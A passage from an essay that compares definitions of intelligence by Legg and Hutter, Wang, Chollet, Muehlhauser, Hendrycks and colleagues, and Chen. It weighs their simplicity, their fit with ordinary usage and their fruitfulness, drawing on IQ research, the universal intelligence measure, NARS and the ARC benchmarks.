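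Legg and Hutter's formula can give these two people different scores, because every attempt is an action. If an alarm goes off after 100 attempts and the code is random, the first person has only a 1% chance of getting in. Legg and Hutter also point out that their measure favours agents that learn quickly from past data. But the formula doesn't count searching done between actions. If one chess program examines a billion positions before each move and another examines a hundred, they get the same score as long as they choose the same moves.

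The resource condition therefore matters for searches inside the agent, where ordinary usage is less firm than Wang suggests. He cites no survey, and it is sensible to check every possibility when there are only three. Exhaustive search seems stupid mainly when there is a shortcut to find. Banning it would be too strict. Wang's definition allows it, but an intelligent system can't rely on having enough time for it.

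### A machine that stores every answer

Maudlin's example of a huge table of replies goes back to the philosopher Ned Block, who described such a machine in 1981. The machine only looks up replies, yet it could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages.

Legg and Hutter accept that the same objection applies to their measure and to any other test of outward behaviour. They answer that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. This suits their purpose of describing powerful machines and keeps the definition simple, since nobody has to look inside the agent. But it gives up the judgment, which many people hold firmly, that an agent using such a table isn't intelligent.

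One proposed repair, by the computer scientist David Dowe, would add a condition to the Turing test requiring the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject. For example, a table of products for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, and extending it to 9,999 takes 100 million, while a program for long multiplication stays the same length. Dowe's condition excludes the table and keeps the program, but most people don't call the program intelligent either. Testers would also have to look inside each machine and decide how much compression is enough. Wang's definition excludes both the table and the program because neither changes with experience, so Dowe's condition adds nothing for someone who already accepts Wang's definition.

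### Ten billion dollars

Some people define intelligence relative to the resources used. In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser starts from Legg and Hutter's informal definition and imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. The money would let him achieve his goals in many more environments, but he doubts anyone would say it had made him more intelligent. He therefore divides a person's power to achieve goals by the resources used, and calls the result "efficient cross-domain optimization", a phrase from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

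The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, adopted the same working definition. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) supports it by comparing two agents that are equally good at getting what they want, though one needs far more resources. The one that needs fewer seems to be acting more intelligently.

Dividing achievement by spending overcorrects. Suppose Muehlhauser can achieve goals worth 10 points with $50,000, and goals worth 1,000 points with $10 billion. His achievements grow 100 times and his spending 200,000 times, so his score falls to 1/2,000 of what it was, even though the gift was supposed to leave his intelligence unchanged. The score would stay the same only if the last dollar were as useful as the first. He could keep his old score by leaving the extra money in the bank, but then spending it sensibly would lower his score.

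A ratio also favours agents that do very little. Someone who picks up a banknote from the pavement gets a high return on little effort, and so does a thermostat that keeps a room warm using very little electricity. To calculate the ratio, someone has to decide how many minutes are worth a dollar or a unit of memory. MIRI admits that its definition is vague, and says a more precise one would need a standard distribution of preferences, a standard distribution of environments and a penalty for using resources.

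It would be simpler to compare agents that have the same resources. The gift makes no difference to what Muehlhauser could achieve with 50,000 dollars, and of the two agents in MIRI's case, the more economical one would achieve more on a fixed budget. Intelligence testers already equalize resources when they give everyone an hour and a pencil. If everyone gets the same amount of time and money, we don't need to divide achievement by resources or set an exchange rate between the two.

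This repair requires a line between an agent and its resources. A person's brain is clearly part of the person, unlike their money, so we wouldn't give the clever rat a larger brain before comparing it with a human. The line is less clear for computers, because an engineer can give a computer more processors almost as easily as more money. A researcher comparing programs might give them equal hardware, but one comparing whole machines would not.

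Muehlhauser says it doesn't matter whether his definition matches anyone's intuitive one, since he has replaced the word "intelligence" with what he means by it. But he divided by resources because people wouldn't call him more intelligent after the gift. If usage didn't matter, the gift would be no reason to prefer the longer definition.

### Skill, difficulty, priors and experience

François Chollet's 2019 measure also divides, but by information. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, the measure comes to

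skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The terms have the following meanings:

- **Skill** is the level of performance that the system has to reach.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the task goes beyond the training. It is the share of the shortest good solution that a system could not get from the shortest program that fits its training examples.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts.
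- **Experience** is the share that it receives during training. Irrelevant information doesn't count, and neither does anything the system already knows.

The last three are fractions of a description length, measured in bits.

Suppose two systems learn a card game well enough to win 80% of their games, and the shortest program that plays this well takes 1,000 bits. Both start with 100 of those bits built in. The first trains on an enormous number of games, which supply another 700 bits, so it has to work out only 200 itself. The second gets 300 bits from a few games and has to work out the other 600.

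| System | Skill | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on many games | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Trained on a few games | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The two systems play equally well, but the second scores six times as high. The first would still have scored 0.2 if its designers had built in 700 bits and left it only 100 bits to learn from games.

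The extra terms deal with several awkward cases at once. Block's machine has every answer built in, so it scores zero if difficulty includes only what goes beyond both training and built-in knowledge, as it does in one version of Chollet's formula. Ten billion dollars could buy more training data, but the data would count as experience and lower the score.

In Chollet's formula for intelligence, "efficiency" means economy with information. He mentions that one could also count computing, time, energy and risk, but he leaves them out. A system that searched exhaustively, testing every possible program against three examples, might learn from very little data, and it would score extremely well even if it took a century. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker asks what "efficiency" means in Chollet's definition. The other doubts that our intuitive notion of intelligence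 reduces entirely to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it.

The measure is also much less simple than the formula for one task suggests. The full version averages over a set of tasks and over the possible courses of training for each. Someone has to choose the tasks, a weight and a required skill level for each task, and a probability for each course of training. With ten tasks and three courses of training for each, that makes ten weights, ten skill levels and twenty probabilities, since the third probability for each task follows from the other two. Legg and Hutter leave only the reference machine unspecified, and Chollet's measure needs a reference machine too.

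Chollet narrows the choice of tasks by aiming at "a specifically human-like form of intelligence" (quoted by Chen). This helps someone who wants to compare programs with people, but it fits poorly with Wang's requirement that a definition leave room for intelligence unlike ours.

Chen rejects Chollet's definition partly because he thinks it assumes unlimited data, computing power and time. Chollet's view on data is nearly the opposite. He divides by priors and experience to stop developers from getting a high score through training data or built-in knowledge. The formula makes no assumption about computing power, and using more of it doesn't lower the score.

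Chen also says Chollet's definition assumes a constant rate of learning. He imagines one student who learns quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but learns faster than her after 90%. Chollet's measure doesn't require a constant rate, because it is based on how much experience each student needed to reach a chosen level. The first student might do better at 80% and the second at 99%. The level is a free parameter, which makes the definition less simple but doesn't make it depend on a false assumption.

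Chen also objects that computers can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, so they would count as far more intelligent than people. That would follow if efficiency meant speed, but Chollet's measure gives no credit for pure memorising, because a task that requires nothing beyond the training examples has a difficulty of zero.

Chen's objection about age still holds. Children learn many things more easily than adults, so he infers that intelligence would decline as people grow up. Chollet's measure makes this problem worse in one respect, because it gives an adult who learns Italian quickly less credit if she already knew Spanish. But Chen also notes that people call children gifted more often for learning fast than for knowing a lot. The measure is a good explicatum for aptitude but a bad one for what someone can already do.

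### Ten abilities with equal weights

A definition can also become more complex by listing abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% has general intelligence. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on which test results are correlated.

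The linguist Brett Reynolds soon objected to the equal weights. In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), he argues that they aren't neutral, because they amount to a strong claim that every ability matters equally. He suggests other weights, which he calls illustrative, based mainly on how closely each ability is related to the common factor in human test results. The table gives two OpenAI models' published scores for each ability, out of 10, and Reynolds's weights.

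| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Reynolds's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
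| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 100% |

Reynolds complains that a system that can't store new memories loses only 10 points under equal weights. But it loses even less under his own weights, which count storage for only 7% and raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64.

An equally weighted score also depends on how one divides the abilities. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory usually treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability. If we merge the two and give each of the nine resulting abilities the same weight, GPT-5 gets about 61. The rule "count everything equally" therefore still has free parameters, because deciding what counts as one ability amounts to choosing weights.

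The list does fix some faults of shorter definitions. A chess computer or a program that only did arithmetic would score badly on nearly everything. Because psychologists settled the structure beforehand, a developer can't select only the abilities a system already has. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits definitions of general intelligence, counts this as a strength. It adds that the list doesn't separately require coping with new conditions, which is different from covering many areas.

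The list also classifies some people wrongly. A deaf adult who did perfectly on everything else would lose the 10 points for auditory processing, though hardly anyone would call her less intelligent. One of the skills under reading and writing is knowledge of English usage, so a well-educated person who knew only Japanese would lose points too. Hendrycks and colleagues are defining a level for machines to reach, not ranking people, and a tester could easily switch languages. Still, these cases are a reason not to use the list as a general definition of intelligence.

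The list might be worth its length if something explained why these ten abilities belong together. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the ten come from a list of 16 broad human abilities, with six physical or sensory ones removed. Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and motor skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of a machine's sensors or limbs. This choice is reasonable and partly explains the list, but it doesn't follow from the theory.

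The rest of the answer is that the abilities occur together in people. Reynolds objects that the theory describes this pattern without explaining it. He proposes treating intelligence as what philosophers of science call a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. His example is a biological species, whose members resemble one another because of shared ancestry and reproduction. In people, the mechanisms might include brain development, control of attention and schooling.

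Such a mechanism would give the list a unity that the Columbia Encyclopedia's nine abilities lack. But it would have to exist in machines as well, and GPT-5's scores are a reason to doubt that it does. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, so the ten abilities don't seem to support each other in that system.

Reynolds therefore wants to add tests of whether abilities last. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, he thinks the first score measured something temporary. This is a sensible addition, but one of his indices correlates a system's ten scores before and after a disturbance, so it would stay at its maximum even if every score fell by half.

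*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to combining the list's scores with an arithmetic mean, which lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. One alternative is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the total zero, so GPT-5 would score zero. The emergency doctor with the brain injury would too, which is hard to accept.

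Legg and Hutter's more basic worry was that collections of human tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker isn't just a bundle of special-purpose procedures for answering test questions. That assumption is safe for people and even for apes, but not for computers. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid the problem by describing kinds of task instead of fixing a set of questions, which makes it harder to prepare a system for the test. But ten separate programs, one for each ability, could still do well. Excluding them would require a condition about learning or about how the abilities work together, and that condition might make much of the list unnecessary.

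### Prediction, and benefiting from it

Chen's own proposal adds just one condition to a short definition. He defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction." He includes the benefit condition because prediction alone would count weather forecasting systems as intelligent, and most people don't consider them so. Prediction alone would also rate two people who both expect rain the same, even if only one of them takes an umbrella.

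Requiring the benefit to come from the prediction also fixes the reward-based definition. It excludes both the child who got more marshmallows by mistake and a virus that spreads to a new species.

But Chen's main illustration of benefiting raises the problem of the ten billion dollars again. Two people predict a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses, rents them out when demand is high and makes a fortune. Chen says the second person showed superior intelligence. But reserving presses takes money, and the first person may have made the best choice open to someone without any. Chen holds that an agent with more available actions is generally more likely to benefit, and having ten billion dollars makes many more actions available. He needs to compare people with equal resources, but his definition doesn't include that condition.

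It also doesn't give a rule for combining the two abilities. Suppose one system scores 0.9 for prediction and 0.4 for benefiting, and another scores 0.6 and 0.65. The first is ahead if we average the scores (0.65 to 0.625), but the second is ahead if we multiply them (0.39 to 0.36). Chen says that someone who predicts poorly but thinks of many possible actions can still be highly intelligent, which suggests that one ability can make up for the other, but he doesn't say how far.

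Of Chen's criteria, the definition best meets similarity. It fits the way people praise someone for foreseeing a danger and avoiding it, and the fable of the crow that drops pebbles into a pitcher to raise the water. For fruitfulness, Chen suggests tests in simulated worlds, which seem practical. A person and a laundry robot could each say when they expect rain and decide when to bring in the washing, and testers could then check how wet the clothes were.

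Chen's argument that his definition is more exact is weak. He says it is closer to the way people predict, but that is a point about similarity rather than exactness. "Benefit" is also vague. Chen discusses an animal that licks its wound, which looks intelligent to someone who thinks licking helps wounds heal and unintelligent to someone who thinks it causes infection. He accepts this because the ordinary concept is partly subjective. But he criticised other definitions for using words that observers can interpret as they like, and he should hold his own definition to the same standard.

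The extra condition complicates the definition by more than one clause. Chen divides prediction into slow and fast kinds. Slow prediction works without any outside trigger and requires knowledge, reasoning and updating. Fast prediction responds to events such as an approaching truck, and requires knowledge and recognizing patterns. Benefiting requires thinking of possible actions and judging how good a situation is. A full statement of the definition would have to explain all of these, just as the test-score definition has to explain its subtests when stated in full.

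The division also leads Chen to conclude that the AI agents now common in business are not intelligent, because they lack either the slow kind of prediction or the ability to benefit, and that we still can't measure the intelligence of today's AI systems. His definition therefore doesn't yet allow the fair comparisons between machines and people that he wants.

A researcher could keep most of what is useful with a smaller addition and define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by predicting the results of one's actions. This excludes the lucky child, the virus, the weather forecast, and the thermostat that was a problem for McCarthy's definition, since a thermostat only reacts to the temperature. It doesn't require two kinds of prediction or a rule for combining two scores. It would still include a chess program that works through millions of positions the same way every time, so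 excluding that program would require another condition, about learning.

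## Do simpler definitions lead to more research results?

Zoologists accepted a concept of fish that left out whales because it helped them discover more. If simple definitions of intelligence usually led to more discoveries too, researchers would have a good reason to choose one even if it fitted ordinary usage less well. Whether they do depends on what counts as a result, and Carnap, Wang and Chen each count something different.

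### Laws, designs and tests

Carnap called a concept fruitful if it was "useful for the formulation of many universal statements", in a passage that Chen quotes. These statements are laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. Carnap generally expected measurements to be more fruitful than comparisons, and comparisons more fruitful than simple classes. "Intelligent" names a class, "more intelligent than" makes a comparison, and an IQ score is a measurement.

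Wang wants a definition that gives a research team a clear goal and helps it make design decisions. The definition should separate the features of human intelligence that a machine needs from those it doesn't. A team that follows his definition has to build a machine that learns while it works, but the machine doesn't have to talk like a person.

Because nobody can count future discoveries, Chen looks for two signs that a definition may prove fruitful. One is that researchers can test it with reasonable resources. They could not do so, at least with current technology, if intelligence were defined as the total electrical activity of the brain over some period. The other is that a system that beats another in the test should also be likely to beat it in similar situations outside the test.

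A definition can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Psychologists have found many regularities in test scores, and the scores are easy to obtain, so the test-score definition does well by Carnap's standard and, for people, by Chen's. But it gives engineers little idea of what to build, and Chen warns that it even encourages developers to train a system on each subtest separately. Wang's definition, by contrast, has led to a detailed design but few laws, and it has no agreed test.

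### What test scores predict

Definitions based on test scores have the longest research record. Psychologists' central finding is that people who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on others. A battery of ten subtests contains 45 pairs, and nobody could have known in advance that all 45 correlations would be positive. People who spent more time on words might have had less time for numbers, which would have made those two scores correlate negatively.

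Han van der Maas and colleagues defended Boring's definition in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014). People who score well on one kind of cognitive test tend to score well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. According to the passage that Chen quotes, this pattern extends from scholastic tests to tests of social intelligence, and the core of intelligence research rests on it. Test scores also correlate strongly with academic achievement. Chen thinks this made the tests so useful in psychology, education and law.

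The pattern is a law of the kind Carnap wanted, but it has more than one possible explanation. A common factor would produce it, and so would abilities that help one another develop, as when reading helps a child learn history. The pattern may also depend on which skills a society teaches together. In Usenge, children who knew more about herbal remedies tended to know fewer English words.

Machines may not follow the same pattern. Researchers have built programs specifically to solve IQ test problems, and such a program's score is no evidence of what else it can do. Chen also imagines two AI agents, one of them trained on material resembling the test. That agent could score higher even if the other were better at everything else, and training data is now so vast that such overlap is hard to check for.

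Developers usually train newer AI models on more material of every kind, so the models' scores on different IQ subtests could rise together without any common ability behind them. The tendency of newer models to get higher IQ scores therefore doesn't establish that the tests measure something real in them, though some people take it as evidence of this. Psychologists can use a child's score to help predict her school results because they have followed many similar children. They would need new evidence to make such predictions for a machine.

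### Running the universal intelligence measure

Mathematicians can prove theorems about Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, which gives it an advantage by Carnap's standard. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness mention two results about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI gets the highest possible score, and it eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so. The second result excludes certain environments because some mistakes are permanent, such as pressing the wrong button and ending all future reward.

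The result that AIXI gets the highest score is less of a discovery than it seems, because Hutter designed AIXI to maximise expected reward using the same kind of weights. Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI scores nearly the lowest on some reference machines. That result undermines the measure, but a simple count of theorems would still count it in the measure's favour.

Legg and Veness also turned the formula into a test that a computer can run. Since nobody can calculate the exact weights, they generated random programs to use as environments. If a computer chooses each bit by a simulated coin toss, a particular ten-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, which is the weight the formula gives to a ten-bit description. An agent's average reward over a large sample then estimates its score. The estimate differs slightly from the original measure, because an environment comes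 up more often if several programs describe it.

To make this work, they had to settle several things that the formula leaves open:

- **Reference machine:** they used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random symbols.
- **Time limit:** an environment had 1,000 computing steps to respond to each action, and they discarded programs that took longer.
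- **Rewards:** each reward lay between −100 and 100, and they added up the rewards over a trial of fixed length.
- **Zero point:** they ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acted at random scored zero.

Legg and Veness tested six agents. The simplest acted at random, and the next tracked each action's average reward but ignored its observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that uses observations. The last was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents' scores rose in that order, as the researchers expected. MC-AIXI's score also rose when it searched further before each action.

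Small changes to the reference machine made no important difference to these results. Legg and Veness found this encouraging, though they admit that they tried only one basic machine. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but many had more than 20, and once programs reached about 30 symbols, the researchers often could not understand the environments.

Legg and Veness judged the test by whether it gave higher scores to agents they already thought were more intelligent. This is a sensible way to check an approximation, but it added little to what they knew. A more informative result was that MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials, apparently because its complicated model of the world took longer to learn. The ranking therefore depends partly on trial length, which is not in Legg and Hutter's formula.

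It is also unclear whether scores on tests of this kind reflect ability outside the test. Legg and Veness describe a related test, by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. Its environments had only three, six or nine states, randomly connected. Legg and Veness suspect that such environments suit algorithms better than people, and they think the test departs too far from the universal measure. People can do a great deal outside the test that the program can't, so the test fails Chen's second check.

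### Wang's reasoning system

Wang used his definition to design a computer system called NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System). By his definition, a system that solves each type of problem by a fixed procedure is not intelligent, but every computer follows fixed procedures. He therefore fixed only the small steps and let the system combine them differently for each problem, much as a cook who can chop, boil and fry makes dinner from whatever is in the kitchen.

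In Wang's design, the small steps are rules of inference, which cover analogy and generalising from examples as well as deduction. NARS attaches a measure of evidence to each belief instead of treating some beliefs as certain, since new experience could contradict any of them. It also divides its time among many tasks by priority. If someone asks the same question twice, NARS may follow different steps and reach a different answer, because its beliefs and priorities have changed since. Wang says that attention and forgetting result from this process without being programmed separately.

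Wang's definition is fruitful by his own standard, because its condition of insufficient knowledge and resources influenced nearly every major decision in the design of NARS. Plain "adaptation" could hardly have done that. But clear guidance can turn out to be bad. Evidence that this guidance is good would have to show that NARS learns useful things better than its rivals do.

That is hard to show, because Wang thinks that in principle NARS can't be compared with systems built for a very different idea of intelligence. He mainly proposes comparing versions of NARS with one another. For systems with similar aims, he recommends measuring how their scores change with experience. Suppose one program scores 80 both before and after a month of practice, while another goes from 20 to 50. Although the first solves more problems, the second has shown more ability to learn, which is closer to what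 Wang means by intelligence.

A researcher could give such a test to NARS and to a language model, whatever their designers intended, and at least see which learned more from the same month. Wang expects no single test to settle the matter, since any choice of problems favours some systems, so he wants evidence from many tests. This is reasonable, but it makes his definition harder to judge than one that comes with a public benchmark.

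### The ARC benchmarks

Chollet introduced his learning-efficiency definition in 2019 together with a test, the ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Wang finds Chollet's definition close to his own in some respects, but considers the puzzles too narrow for NARS because they are entirely visual.

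Systems have recently improved very quickly. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, released its 2026 results on 4 December. The winner scored 91.25%, and four teams passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. A player must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). AI models now come close to that, but their scores depend heavily on the software around them. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. An alternative setup preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

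| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The standard setup is a little like having someone play chess when she forgets everything after each move except what she wrote down. If she loses, we can't tell whether she learns slowly or takes poor notes. Chollet's definition doesn't specify whether this memory is part of the system or part of its surroundings. Dividing achievement by resources raised a similar problem, because it required a line between an agent and its resources.

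OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives another reason for caution. The low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, puzzled the company because the model had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and condensed its conversations. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but the Foundation's results show the same large effect. A low score in the standard setup is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn new things.

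An ARC score also isn't a value of Chollet's formula, because nobody has measured a large model's built-in knowledge and training in bits. The puzzles control for both indirectly, by requiring only very basic knowledge and presenting situations the solver hasn't seen. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize also counts actions, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This shows how efficiently it learned within a game, but not how much experience it needed beforehand. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, which is another kind of efficiency and doesn't appear in Chollet's formula.

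Chen rates learning efficiency as satisfactory on fruitfulness, partly because it encourages researchers to look for better designs instead of collecting more data. The competition offers some support for this. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score on the private one. In early 2027, the Foundation plans to release a fourth version that will require systems to invent new ideas. It isn't clear that this version will still test learning efficiency.

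### Did the definitions produce the results?

The two definitions that Chen rates lower for simplicity, test scores and learning efficiency, arguably have the best records. Psychologists have used the test-score definition for about a century, and benchmarks for learning efficiency attracted 8,466 teams in 2026. This is weak evidence against the idea that simpler definitions are more fruitful, because even if simplicity had no effect, the two least simple of four definitions would have the best records one time in six.

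The four definitions have also had very different amounts of time to produce results. Legg and Hutter published theirs in 2007, and Chollet published his in 2019. Someone comparing definitions in 2018 would have found no results for learning efficiency in Chollet's sense.

In several cases the results came before the definition. Binet and Simon devised their test 18 years before Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test, so his definition can't have made testing successful. Q-learning dates from 1989, and Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000, seven years before he and Legg published the universal intelligence measure. These methods might have developed in much the same way if nobody had defined intelligence as maximising reward.

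Research that starts from a definition can still succeed for other reasons. The ARC competitions awarded nearly a million dollars in prizes in 2026, and difficult puzzles with that much prize money would attract entrants whatever the theory behind them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two public leaderboards. It used an existing language model, compressed to run on limited hardware, and agents that tested possible rules and recorded the results in files. Frieder attributes the entry's success to many such choices working together. Recording tested rules fits the idea of efficient learning quite well, but compressing a model to save memory would be useful under any definition.

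In three cases, researchers got results from a definition by adding detail to a shorter idea. Legg and Veness had to choose a programming language, a time limit and a trial length before they could test anything. Wang needed his conditions about knowledge and resources to design NARS, and Chollet needed actual puzzles for his test. The short version was still useful because different teams could add different details, as Insa-Cabrera's team and Legg and Veness did when they built tests from the same formula.

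### Should precision wait for a theory?

The psychologist James Flynn argued that this kind of detail can also come too early. In *Intelligence: Pre-Theory and Post-Theory* (2014), he wrote that before there is a theory, researchers can use a broad concept to decide roughly where to look. For intelligence, he was content with "solving problems of cognitive complexity". Once researchers have a theory, they can use it to define the concept exactly and measure it.

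Flynn's example was the question of how heavenly bodies affect one another's movements. Descartes said that the sun creates a whirlpool that carries the planets round, Newton said that bodies attract one another across space, and Einstein said that mass curves the space around it. The question was broad enough to allow all three answers. If astronomers had required every theory to describe attraction across space, they would have ruled out Einstein's in advance.

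Flynn thought the psychologist Arthur Jensen had made this mistake with *g*, the common factor in test results. Jensen dismissed the rise in IQ scores over the generations as hollow because it did not correlate with *g*. Flynn replied that people really had become better at solving complex problems, and that skills unrelated to *g* help predict how well students do at university. He was defending the importance of his own discovery, but his objection is sound, because a finding that doesn't fit a theory's central concept may still be important, and a field that ignores such findings will learn less.

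Newton's case also supports the other side. His theory was exact enough for astronomers to notice that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) per century more than it predicted. Einstein's theory later explained the difference. Astronomers with only a broad question about how heavenly bodies affect each other would not have known there was anything to explain.

The main danger of a precise definition is that someone will use it to decide what other people may study. Legg and Veness could not have run their test on a phrase as vague as Flynn's, and they did no harm to psychologists who were studying something else. Jensen's concept of *g* became an obstacle when he used it to judge whether a rise in scores was worth investigating.

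Flynn's argument is mainly about exactness and affects simplicity only indirectly. His preferred phrase is short but vague, while Legg and Hutter's formula is short and exact, apart from the choice of reference machine. An early definition can be simple in either way. If researchers expect to learn much more about intelligence, a vague definition is easier to keep as they learn, but an exact one makes it easier to notice when they were wrong.
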